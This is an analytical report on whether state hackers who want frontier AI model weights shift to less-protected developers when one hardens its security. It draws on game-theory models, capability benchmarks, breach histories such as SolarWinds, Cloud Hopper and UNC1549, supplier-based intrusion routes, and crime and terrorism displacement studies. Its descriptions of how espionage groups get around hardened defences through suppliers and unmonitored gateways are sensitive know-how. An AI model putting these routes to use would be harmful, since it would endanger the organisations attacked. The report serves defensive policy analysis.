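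Operations also cost the state something. Suppose each costs the equivalent of 42 in the three-developer example, so the initial net gains are 8, 18 and 21. If six units are split one, two and three, every target is worth 40 or less, and the state attacks no one. If each developer gets two units, C is still worth 45, so the state attacks it and succeeds half the time. The deterrent fails for all three companies if C gets only two of the three units it needs.

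Cost alone is unlikely to deter a serious state. If the weights were worth $500 million to the state, an OC4 operation using the full $10 million budget would be worth the money if its chance of success were above 2%. An OC5 operation can cost far more, and spending that much would make sense only for a much more valuable model. A shortage of skilled teams may limit a state more than money does, but mainly for OC5 operations, since a top cyber power has enough OC4 capacity to attack several developers.

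Bier also counts retaliation, lost goodwill and withdrawn aid as losses to the attacker. These losses depend on whether the victim notices the attack, so better detection can displace an attack, as can making break-ins harder. Suppose being caught reduces the state's gain by 20 and every developer detects one operation in ten. Leaving aside other losses and expenses, the state's expected gains from attacking A, B and C are 48, 58 and 61. If C improves its detection to three in ten, the expected gain from attacking it falls to 57 and the state prefers B.

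Raising the penalty from the victims' government from 20 to 200, with a one-in-ten chance of detection everywhere, lowers the state's gain from attacking each developer by another 18. The state's order of preference stays the same, so no developer becomes safer by making a rival a more likely target. The threat has to be credible and cover every developer whose model the state might want, including those in other countries.

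As operations become more expensive for the state, the companies' security spending may first rise and then fall. The companies may decide that deterrence is not worth the price when operations are very cheap, and they do not need it when operations are very expensive. In the example, deterring the state with security takes 15 units if an operation costs 12, six if it costs 42, one if it costs 62, and none if it costs 65. Bier's model shows the same pattern for the best level of protection.

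An attacker can also respond to stronger defences by trying harder. Bono models one attacker and one defender who both invest in AI, where the attacker's investment makes the defender's less effective. In some cases, the attacker's best investment rises as the defender starts to spend and falls only once the defences are strong. A developer that makes modest improvements might therefore attract more effort from attackers. Bono also notes that a state seeking a very valuable target may respond to better detection by switching to simpler methods against the same target. This weakens the argument that hardening one developer diverts attackers to another, if that developer's model has no close substitute.

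Bono applies the theory to several defenders and expects them to spend too much on private protection and too little on shared detection. Bono argues for this pattern but does not derive it from a game between the defenders.

Two other games about AI security published in 2026 involve different choices. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a developer first decides when to release a model useful to both hackers and software defenders, who then race to exploit or repair flaws. Releasing the model to defenders early gives them a lead that a simultaneous release does not. The attacker uses the released model and does not choose which company to steal from.

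*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models one defender who divides money between testing an AI system for flaws and repairing them after an attack. The attacker sees this split and decides how hard to search for a way in. The paper derives the cheapest combination of testing and repair that makes searching unprofitable. A deterred attacker gives up, because the model contains no other developer to attack.

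## Could a thief get a comparable model from a less protected developer?

The least protected developer is a state's best target only if its model is nearly as useful to the state as its rivals' models. Test scores give a rough idea of how much the models differ. There is less evidence about how much the developers' security differs, because they publish little about it.

### How close the leading models are

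Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and the best models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows each developer's best score in Epoch's data as of 1 September 2026. The last column converts each developer's gap to the highest score into months at that rate.

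| Developer | Best model | Score | 90% interval | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | Under 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 5 |
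| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 6 |

Anthropic and OpenAI are effectively level, since the gap between their scores is much smaller than the uncertainty in either. Google, xAI and Meta are five or six months behind, in the same part of the ranking as three Chinese developers. These data predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that month, and they leave out models that companies have not released. Google's entry comes from its cheaper Flash line, so Google may have a better model.

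The lead among AI models changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But in many of these changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. In Epoch's list of record-setting models, OpenAI led from September 2024 to June 2026 except for about six weeks, when Google led in two short periods. Anthropic then took the lead. Neither xAI nor Meta led in that period.

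A standard state operation (OC4 on RAND's scale) can last a year, long enough for the lead to change several times. A state therefore has to pick a company that will probably have a leading model when the break-in succeeds, and the record since 2024 points to OpenAI and, more recently, Anthropic. A state that would settle for a model half a year behind has at least three more American companies to choose from.

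However, that state could also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, for free. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as open-weight, and in the table it scores slightly above the best models from Google, xAI and Meta. On this measure, a state would gain nothing by stealing a released model from any of those three, however weak their security, and would get a better model than Kimi K3 only by stealing from Anthropic or OpenAI.

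Kimi K3 is an unusually strong open-weight model. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months, so the lag depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models of all kinds trailed American ones by an average of seven months after 2023, with a range of four to 14.

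The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found that the gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. According to NDTV, the institute estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had put the gap at six to ten months.

### Where the average misleads

A thief may want one specific ability rather than the best overall performance. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level of cyber ability, the top of its scale, so a thief who wanted that ability from OpenAI would have to take Astra's weights. It is harder to tell whether a rival has an equally capable model, because each company rates its own models on its own scale, and the lack of a similar label elsewhere doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

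A thief may have only one company to steal from while a developer has a capability it hasn't yet released to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were already using the model to find and fix flaws before its public release, though their access doesn't mean they had its weights.

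A cheaper model can also come closer to the leading models on a particular task than it does on average. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 trails the top Anthropic and OpenAI models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a similar result in hacking. A Security, an Israeli company, built web applications with planted flaws and tested two Chinese open-weight models and five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run.

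That is weak evidence that open models have caught up in hacking. Each test environment held 14 flaws, so the gap between 93% and 86% is about one flaw. Most of the flaws were within reach of the better models, so the test could hardly have shown a large lead at the top. The company also didn't test any Anthropic models. The result does suggest that a state may have little need for a stolen model to attack ordinary targets, such as poorly maintained websites, though it might still need one to break into well-defended systems.

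### What a thief needs besides the weights

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. If the weights took up two terabytes and each chip had 100 gigabytes of memory, one running copy would need at least 20 chips, which any government could obtain. A thousand copies, working as a large team of automated researchers, would need at least 20,000 chips, which fewer states could spare. The countries that could gain most from stealing a model that can do research are therefore those that already have many chips.

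Even leading Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. In July 2026 the White House science director said that Moonshot may have trained models on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain, according to a release from the US House Homeland Security Committee. If that is right, a Chinese developer that stole a model would not need chips to train it but would still need chips to run it.

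The thief also needs software to split the model across many chips and answer requests. Free tools already do this for open-weight models, so a competent team could probably adapt them, though an unusual architecture would take longer. The model's performance also depends on the software around it. A Security ran every model as part of a system of four cooperating agents, and a thief who took only the weights would have to build a similar system.

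Training methods matter to a state that wants to build its own next model. Banerjee argues that the weights reveal little about these methods, but that a thief might be able to extract a developer's secrets by questioning a model trained on the company's internal documents. A reader commenting on his post doubts that this would work with current models. A state that already has a strong AI programme could use the weights immediately and improve them with further training, but it would still be behind on whatever the developer did next.

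### Cheaper ways to get similar abilities

A company can distill a rival's model without breaking in, by paying for access to the product, collecting its answers and training on them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committees' chairmen want Congress to act against Chinese models, so they have an interest in that conclusion, and "much" is imprecise. Still, American agencies have made similar accusations, and the White House science director said that Moonshot may have run a secret platform for large-scale distillation.

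Unlike theft, distillation requires the copying company to have a reasonable model of its own to start from and enough chips to train it. The company can also learn only from what the original model will answer, so it can't copy an unreleased model or abilities that the developer withholds from customers. Distillation is therefore a good substitute for theft only when the target model has been released.

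Distillation can also have a weakest link. If several companies sell access to comparable models, a copier can use whichever company is slowest to notice and block the copying, however well the companies protect their weights.

A thief could also use a comparable model through stolen access. *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI programmers that reported breaches between October and early November 2026. In several cases the intruders were after the keys that let customers use AI models. Someone tested one victim's key within 30 minutes of stealing it, and four days later used it to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. With another victim's key, a single address made about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and more than a million of them succeeded.

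A million successful requests would yield a billion tokens, assuming a thousand tokens per answer, and American agencies have described Chinese distillation as drawing billions of tokens. In these cases, Wiz found signs of resale but not of distillation. Still, a thief can get a great deal of output from a model, at a customer's expense, without breaking into the developer's own systems.

Open-weight models substitute best for stolen ones when the motive is misuse. CBS quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, as calling their safeguards "effectively meaningless". A state that wants a model without restrictions already has several to choose from, so it would steal a closed one only for the extra ability. The congressional report warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary tests may miss, so a government other than China's might also distrust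 them.

### How fast a stolen model loses value

If free models keep improving at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, they would close Claude Fable 5's lead of about five points over Kimi K3 in a little over four months.

A thief also loses time getting the model to work, and gains time by stealing it before release. Let *r* be the number of months between the theft and the model's public release, *g* the number of months that free models then take to catch up, and *s* the number of months the thief needs for setting up. The stolen model stays ahead of free ones for

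*r* + *g* − *s*

months. Take Epoch's average lag of four months for *g* and assume one month for *s*. A theft on the day of release gives the thief three months, and a theft six months before release gives nine. Three months after release *r* is −3, and the thief gains nothing. A developer that keeps its best models in-house for longer therefore makes them more valuable to steal.

This estimate covers only how long the model would stay ahead, but a state could use a short lead to gain something that would still be useful once the model was out of date, such as a weapon design, intelligence from a hacked network or faster progress in its own AI research. Banerjee's example is a model that speeds up AI research fivefold. Nine months with it might produce as much progress as almost four years of ordinary research, if the speed-up held and the state had enough chips.

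A stolen model's hacking ability may lose value faster than its general ability, because defenders can use similar models to repair flaws before an attacker exploits them. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos appeared. Repairs offer only partial protection, because many organisations are slow to install them and attackers can learn from disclosures where to look.

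A state that wanted to keep the theft secret would also have to give up public uses of the model. Banerjee points out that a developer can train its model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase, and then check whether a suspicious public service gives that response. He adds that a theft could lead developers to tighten their security, so an attacker might get only one chance. That would be a reason to wait for a more valuable model, and to go first to the company most likely to have it.

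### What developers promise

The commitments that Bengio and colleagues found cover attacks by criminal groups and insiders, but not by states. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI claimed security sufficient against a "motivated non-state actor".

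Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND security levels that rise with a model's abilities, with the highest for models that could automate AI research. Using RAND's levels makes the framework easier to compare with an outside standard, but they are targets, not evidence of how well the company is defended. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and some of its promises now depend on what rivals do. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no reason to guard weights that they publish, though they too may hold unreleased models that a state would want.

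The published commitments differ mainly in how they treat criminals and insiders, but the question here is how well developers would withstand a state. Two developers with the same commitment could differ greatly in how hard they would be for an intelligence agency to steal from, and a company with no commitment could be better protected than either.

Outside ratings do little to settle this. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, relies on published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. These sources can show whether a company has a policy, but they reveal little about whether an intruder would get through.

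*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation published in the Indian Express in November 2026, gives an idea of what such documents leave out. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. Three said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of the tools its researchers use to test new models, although staff often modified those tools.

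OpenAI disputes part of this. It says that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, that the shared store does not hold model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Reuters also reports that in August an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, but outsiders cannot tell how much that helped. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, competitive pressure affects every developer, and those trying to catch up may feel it most.

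### What intruders have taken

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights. Later reports describe several breaches at AI companies, but none establishes that an intruder copied a frontier model's weights.

| Case | What the intruder reached, or allegedly reached |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details of GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker saw only company-wide chat channels. |
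| Google, arrest in 2024 and conviction in 2026 | Thousands of pages about Google's AI technology, which a former employee stole on behalf of China |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Some internal systems, including the shared code store. Researchers from a security company got in through employees' accounts. |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Chat channels with sensitive model details, according to the start-up that broke in. Anthropic says the data included business contacts and basic account records. |
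| OpenAI, October 2026 | Prosecutors charged an engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. |

These cases suggest that know-how is easier to steal than weights. It is spread across chat channels, documents and people's heads, and a page of notes is much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of data.

OpenAI appears three times in the table and xAI and Meta don't appear at all, but this doesn't show that OpenAI is the weakest developer. OpenAI says it is among the most targeted organisations in the world, and journalists watch it closely. A company that never reports a breach may have strong defences or may have failed to notice a breach.

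Companies that run models for others may be easier targets. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for more than 10,000 customers, reported two breaches in October 2026, and accounts of the first one conflict. According to the company's bulletin, as Infobae reports it, there was no evidence that the intruder had reached models or training data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that a later investigation found access to partly built models in some cases. Those would be customers' models, not a frontier developer's, and access does not prove that anyone copied them. Still, a frontier developer that let another company host its weights would depend on that company's security as well as its own.

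At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind xAI's models. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for an account of their defences against such theft. None of the companies immediately replied to Reuters, which reported on the letters (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*).

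Khanna warned that China could erase America's lead in AI with a single click by stealing model weights. This exaggerates the effect of stealing a released model, because the lead over Chinese models has recently been a matter of months and the thief would still have to obtain the chips. The warning is more plausible for an unreleased model that could speed up AI research.

Full answers to his letters would allow the first comparison of how often attackers target each of the five companies, but a low count could mean that few attackers had tried or that the company had missed them. Results of break-in tests that the same outside team ran at all five would be more useful, because they would show how far a skilled intruder gets at each.

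## Do state hackers move to softer targets when one target hardens?

Models of a state choosing between developers predict that hardening one will send the attack to another. This is hard to test on real state hackers because they hide their work and their victims often say little. If displacement does occur, attacks on a target should fall after it improves its security, and attacks on comparable targets should rise by more than the general trend.

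### What would count as displacement

Suppose a developer faces 20 attempted break-ins a year and its rivals face 30 between them. The developer hardens its systems, and the next year it faces 8 attempts and its rivals face 40. Over the same period, attempts on unrelated software companies rise by 20%. On that trend, the developer would have faced 24 attempts and its rivals 36. The developer therefore avoided 16 attempts, of which four moved to its rivals and 12 never took place. Without adjusting for the trend, it would look as if the developer had avoided 12 attempts and ten of them had moved.

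This calculation needs a count of failed attempts as well as successful ones, because a drop in successful break-ins may only mean that the defences work. Researchers also need to wait, because attacks that moved to a rival might come to light many months later. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that the median espionage intrusion investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, had gone unnoticed for 122 days. If the rivals improve their monitoring in the meantime, they will report more attacks even if they suffer no more than before.

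An attacker can also respond to better defences by finding another way into the same organisation. That is a problem for the developer that paid for the defences, but it doesn't harm a rival unless the new route passes through a supplier they share.

### Break-ins through suppliers

The best-known cases of state hackers getting round strong defences all involve suppliers.

In March 2011 RSA, an American security company, disclosed that intruders had stolen information about SecurID, its login system, which uses small devices that display a new code every minute or so. In May intruders attacked Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor that used SecurID. Lockheed said it caught the attack early and lost no customer or programme data. In June RSA confirmed that Lockheed's attackers had used information from the March theft, and it offered to replace customers' devices. In 2012 the head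 of the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence agency, blamed China for the RSA theft.

The attackers needed RSA's information to get into companies that used its authentication products. RSA had no aircraft designs, so it was not a substitute for Lockheed. Press reports named a second defence contractor, L-3 Communications, as the target of similar attempts that spring. This fits a campaign against several contractors at once better than a move from one to another.

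APT10 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat") is a skilled, well-funded Chinese hacking group that pursues its targets for months or years. In 2018, American prosecutors charged two of its alleged members and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, the group began breaking into technology companies and government agencies in about 2006, and by 2014 it was also breaking into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems. Through the providers it could reach their clients. Investigators at PwC and BAE Systems named the campaign against the providers Operation Cloud Hopper.

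Ericsson's experience comes close to a test of displacement. In 2019 Reuters reported that suspected Chinese spies had hacked the Swedish telecoms company five times between 2014 and 2017. Ericsson repelled one wave of attacks in 2015. A year later the intruders returned to Ericsson by a different route, which its security staff could see was a connection to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a service provider.

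Even here, Ericsson's defences may not have caused the change. A service provider gives a hacker access to many clients at once, so APT10 had good reason to attack one whether or not any client had improved its security.

In 2019 hackers entered the systems of SolarWinds, an American company that makes network-management software. The United States later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. From March 2020 SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers updates that contained the hackers' code, and almost 18,000 customers installed them. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies where the hackers had gone further, around 0.6% of those who had installed the code. The hackers had access to thousands of organizations and chose which to pursue based on what those organizations held.

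The hackers didn't depend on SolarWinds, either. The acting head of the American cybersecurity agency said that about 30% of the victims had no direct link to the company. FireEye, a security company, discovered the operation in December 2020 after finding the intruders in its own network. Its disclosure closed the SolarWinds route, but the group kept attacking through suppliers and looked for new ones. In October 2021 Microsoft reported that the same group had targeted more than 140 technology resellers and service providers since May and had probably broken into as many as 14.

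El-Banna, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Frontline Intelligence*, describe UNC1549, a suspected Iranian group that spies on aerospace and defence companies. Defence contractors often protect themselves well, but their suppliers may not, which gives the group "a path of lesser resistance". It uses a supplier's stolen password to log in to a remote desktop that the contractor provides for outside partners, then breaks out of the desktop's restrictions and moves into the contractor's own network. The group still attacks contractors directly too, by sending their staff fake job offers that carry malicious software. It also leaves hidden backdoors that stay silent for months and let it return after the victim has tried to remove it.

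| Case | Did the main target harden first? | Did attacks on it fall? | Did attacks on comparable organisations rise beyond the trend? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and Lockheed | Already well defended, with no clear date of hardening | No public count | No public count | Route |
| Cloud Hopper, at Ericsson | Yes, it repelled a wave in 2015 | Only for a time | No public count | Route |
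| SolarWinds | No clear date of hardening | No public count | No public count | Route, then supplier |
| UNC1549 | Already well defended, with no clear date of hardening | No, the group comes back | No public count | Route |

None of these cases passes the test, because nobody has published the counts it requires. They are also a biased sample, because an investigator who finds an intruder in Lockheed's network can trace the attack back to RSA, but a hacker who looks at a well-defended company and picks another leaves no evidence linking the two.

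### Moving around inside one target

There is better evidence that hackers move from protected to unprotected machines within the same organisation. Many companies now run detection software on their laptops and servers, but it often cannot run on routers, on the gateways staff use to connect from home, or on the hypervisors that let one physical computer act as many. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes state-backed groups carrying out a growing share of their operations on such equipment, and predicts that this will continue as monitoring of ordinary computers improves.

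Patching this equipment does not necessarily drive the hackers away. UNC5221, a Chinese espionage group, exploited two previously unknown flaws in the same remote-access product within three months in 2025. Mandiant interprets this as a determined effort to keep access to these gateways despite the manufacturer's patches.

Poor monitoring is probably not the only reason attackers target gateways, which also face the internet and handle everyone's traffic. Still, this pattern resembles displacement more than anything in the case histories does. It suggests that an attacker blocked at the servers storing an AI developer's weights would look next at the equipment around those servers.

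### What the breach reports can measure

Two of the best-known annual reports on data breaches give very different figures for how often attackers entered through another organisation in 2025, a measure that might reveal displacement. Mandiant found that attackers had entered through a third party in 5% of the cases where it could identify the route. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the American telecoms company Verizon, found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches.

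Mandiant and Verizon measure different things. Mandiant counts a case when an attacker gains access to one organisation's accounts or systems and uses it to reach another. Verizon's category is broader. Its 2024 report also counted breaches through flaws in a supplier's software, so a breach at a company that was slow to install an update could be included. The share also depends on the setting. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that third-party compromise made up 17% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated.

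Verizon's figure doubled from 15% to 30% in the previous edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), and then rose by another 60%. Verizon points to companies' growing reliance on outside services and software, which would raise the figure even if attackers' preferences had not changed. The rise could also reflect displacement, if large companies have improved their defences and pushed attackers towards suppliers.

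The samples also suit this question poorly. Mandiant reports only on its own investigations, so its figures shift with its clients. For example, technology companies overtook financial ones as its largest group of cases in 2025, but that does not necessarily mean that hackers had stopped targeting banks. Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers, but most of the attackers wanted money. Neither report counts the attempts that well-defended companies blocked.

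Espionage is especially likely to be missing from figures on entry routes. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor used by a suspected Chinese group, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. By the time the victim finds the intruder, the record of how it got in is usually gone. Mandiant's 5% excludes all such cases.

Verizon's figures by industry give a rough idea of whether spies use suppliers more than criminals do.

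| Industry | Breaches with an espionage motive | Breaches with third-party involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 21% | 40% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 61% |
| Finance and insurance | 3% | 34% |
| Healthcare | 2% | 32% |

Of the four industries, the two with the most espionage also have the most third-party involvement. That fits the case histories, but four are too few to establish a pattern, and manufacturers have long supply chains no matter who attacks them. Verizon also warns that industries differ in what they must report.

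The main difficulty, which better samples would not solve, is that neither report can show a state moving from one AI developer to another. If a state gave up on one developer and broke into another by exploiting a software flaw, both reports would record an ordinary break-in at the second company. Figures on third-party entry can show only a change in how attackers get in.

### What terrorists did after airports installed metal detectors

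Terrorism researchers have had better data, because hijackings and kidnappings are hard to hide and security measures often start on a known date. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973.

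Their method predicts the number of attacks of each kind from past attacks of every kind, and then checks whether a policy shifted the numbers. A simplified version with two kinds of attack has one equation for hijackings, *H*, and one for other hostage-taking, *K*, in each quarter *t*:

*H*ₜ = *a* + *bH*ₜ₋₁ + *cK*ₜ₋₁ + *dM*ₜ + error

*K*ₜ = *a*′ + *b*′*K*ₜ₋₁ + *c*′*H*ₜ₋₁ + *d*′*M*ₜ + error

*M* is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards. The first three terms on the right stand for what would have happened anyway. Displacement would show up as a negative *d* and a positive *d*′, meaning fewer hijackings and more of the other attacks than past patterns predict.

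Enders and Sandler found this pattern in terrorism. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased, as did assassinations away from diplomatic buildings. Fortifying embassies led in the long run to fewer attacks on American interests but more assassinations. This is the strongest evidence that organised, politically motivated attackers substitute one kind of operation for another.

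In February 1973, a few weeks after the screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, which removed a favourite destination. Some of the fall in hijackings may therefore not have been due to metal detectors. The rise in other attacks is harder to explain by the agreement, though terrorism was changing for many reasons in those years.

The study also measured a change of method, but a change of victim is closer to the question about developers. In 2006 Enders and Sandler asked whether terrorist attacks had moved from rich countries to poor ones after rich countries tightened their security following September 11, 2001. They found no general shift, except in attacks with American casualties, but they did find a shift towards the Middle East and Asia. Tighter security in the West could explain part of that, and so could the wars that began in those regions.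 Terrorists apparently moved between tactics more predictably than between countries.

### What burglars did

Criminologists have long studied whether crime moves elsewhere when one target becomes harder to attack, which they call displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder in a particular place, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some check on whether crime had moved, and these gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or on targets that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

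The 26% is the share of checks in which the reviewers saw signs of movement, not the share of prevented crimes that happened elsewhere, and one evaluation could supply several checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American research centre, explains that two reviewers independently judged whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and it advises treating the numbers as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers also looked more closely at 13 studies and found that where crime did move, less moved on average than was prevented.

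Research on police patrols found a similar result. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed operations that concentrated officers in small areas. It concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to see crime move in.

Criminals often stay put because moving is difficult and risky. In a 2006 study of a crackdown on drug dealing and prostitution in Jersey City, David Weisburd and colleagues found little movement to nearby streets. Offenders told them that a new place meant unfamiliar people, lost customers and more danger. A state hacking team doesn't depend on a familiar neighborhood, and its members draw a salary even if the first target proves difficult. Moving from one American AI company to another would require new research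 on staff and systems, but that is probably a small expense for an operation with a budget of millions. State hackers would therefore probably move more readily than the crime figures suggest. Car-theft studies are closer to the choice between developers because they compare protected cars with unprotected ones, and they show how much a thief's choice depends on what he can see.

One hacking victim's response can protect others too. When FireEye found the SolarWinds intruders in its own network, it announced this publicly, which let other victims search for the same code. RSA's offer to replace its devices also protected other organisations, on a smaller scale. These benefits depend on the first victim's willingness to disclose the breach, whereas a camera on one house can deter burglars from the whole street without its owner telling anyone.

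### A state that attacks everyone

The argument so far assumes a roughly fixed number of attacks, which defences shift from one target to another. The opposing view is that an intelligence agency works from orders to obtain specific things, such as a particular company's designs or a particular ministry's correspondence. If the first attempt fails, the agency tries again. It attacks other organisations whenever they have something it wants, so on this view better security at one company has no effect on the rest.

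Much of the evidence about state hackers fits this view. The spies went back to Ericsson, and UNC1549 prepares for defenders to remove it. SecurityWeek reports that Google's analysts found hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had subjected the defence industry to a "relentless barrage". The total amount of espionage isn't fixed either. Espionage groups made up 16% of the hacking groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before, although part of that increase could reflect which victims called Mandiant.

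Whether attacks move depends partly on whether the state has enough teams to attack every worthwhile target at once. If it does, hardening one target frees a team that has no new target to attack. If it doesn't, the freed team moves to the next target on the list. RAND's estimates of how many operations a state can run suggest that displacement should be weak for standard operations and stronger for the rare top-priority ones.

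Whether hackers move also depends on whether the agency can stop once it has succeeded. Suppose a state wants one frontier model and tries developer A first, with a 40% chance of success. If it fails, it tries developer B, with a 50% chance. B then faces an attack 60% of the time and loses its weights 30% of the time. If A halves its risk to 20%, B faces an attack 80% of the time and loses its weights 40% of the time, so B's added risk offsets half of A's improvement.

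| | A's risk | B's risk | Chance that the state gets a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other, before A hardens | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| One after the other, after A hardens | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Both at once, before A hardens | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Both at once, after A hardens | 20% | 50% | 60% |

If the state attacks both developers at once, B's risk does not change when A hardens. The public's risk, that the state ends up with a model, is the same whether the state attacks the developers at once or one after the other, provided that it would eventually try both and that the two attempts succeed or fail independently. In this example, displacement affects how much A's security harms B but not the public's risk. It would affect the public's risk if the state had time for only one attempt.

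### How far this carries over to AI developers

There is strong evidence that state hackers who are blocked at one entry point will look for another way into the same organisation. A frontier developer that protects its own network should expect attacks through its contractors, software suppliers and the companies that host its models. If two developers share one of these, a single break-in might reach both, much as breaches of defence subcontractors have exposed the secrets of larger firms.

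There is much less evidence that a state would give up on one developer and go to another. No public case shows state hackers doing this, and no public dataset could show how often they do. But the known espionage cases were unlikely to reveal it, because their targets had no close substitutes. Only Lockheed and its partners held Lockheed's designs, and a spy who wanted one US department's emails could not get them from another. Frontier models are closer substitutes for one another, so state hackers might well see an alternative to Anthropic or OpenAI. Terrorism is a better parallel in this respect, because hostages in a building could serve much the same purpose as hostages on an aircraft, and terrorists did switch.

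But the leading developers are few, well known and already under attack. A state with enough hacking teams has little reason to wait for one developer to improve its security before attacking the others.

Partial displacement is therefore the most defensible assumption for released models of similar ability. One developer's better security probably raises its rivals' risk, but by less than it lowers its own. The evidence does not support the claim that all the theft moves elsewhere, but it mostly concerns criminals and terrorists, and state hackers might well behave differently.

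The record of state espionage applies more directly to an unreleased model that no rival can match. If its developer hardened its security, the state would have no comparable target to move to, and the experience of Ericsson and the defence contractors suggests that the attackers would come back by another route.

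## Does it matter whether attackers can see a security measure?

A state that can see which developer has improved its security can attack a different one. If it knows only that one of them has improved, it is more likely to fail whichever one it attacks.

Suppose five developers hold similar models, and a state attacks one of them at random and succeeds half the time. Each developer then has a 10% chance of losing its weights. Developer A improves its security so that an attack on it succeeds only 25% of the time. If the state can see the improvement, it attacks one of the other four. A's risk falls to zero, each rival's rises to 12.5%, and the overall chance of a theft stays at 50%. If the state can't see the improvement, A's risk falls to 5%, each rival's stays at 10%, and the overall chance of a theft falls to 45%.

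Company A therefore gains twice as much from a visible improvement as from a hidden one, though the visible improvement does nothing for the public. A hidden improvement might even protect all five companies. If the state will attack only when it expects at least a 48% chance of success, and it knows that one of the five has improved but not which one, it will attack nobody.

### Window bars and safes

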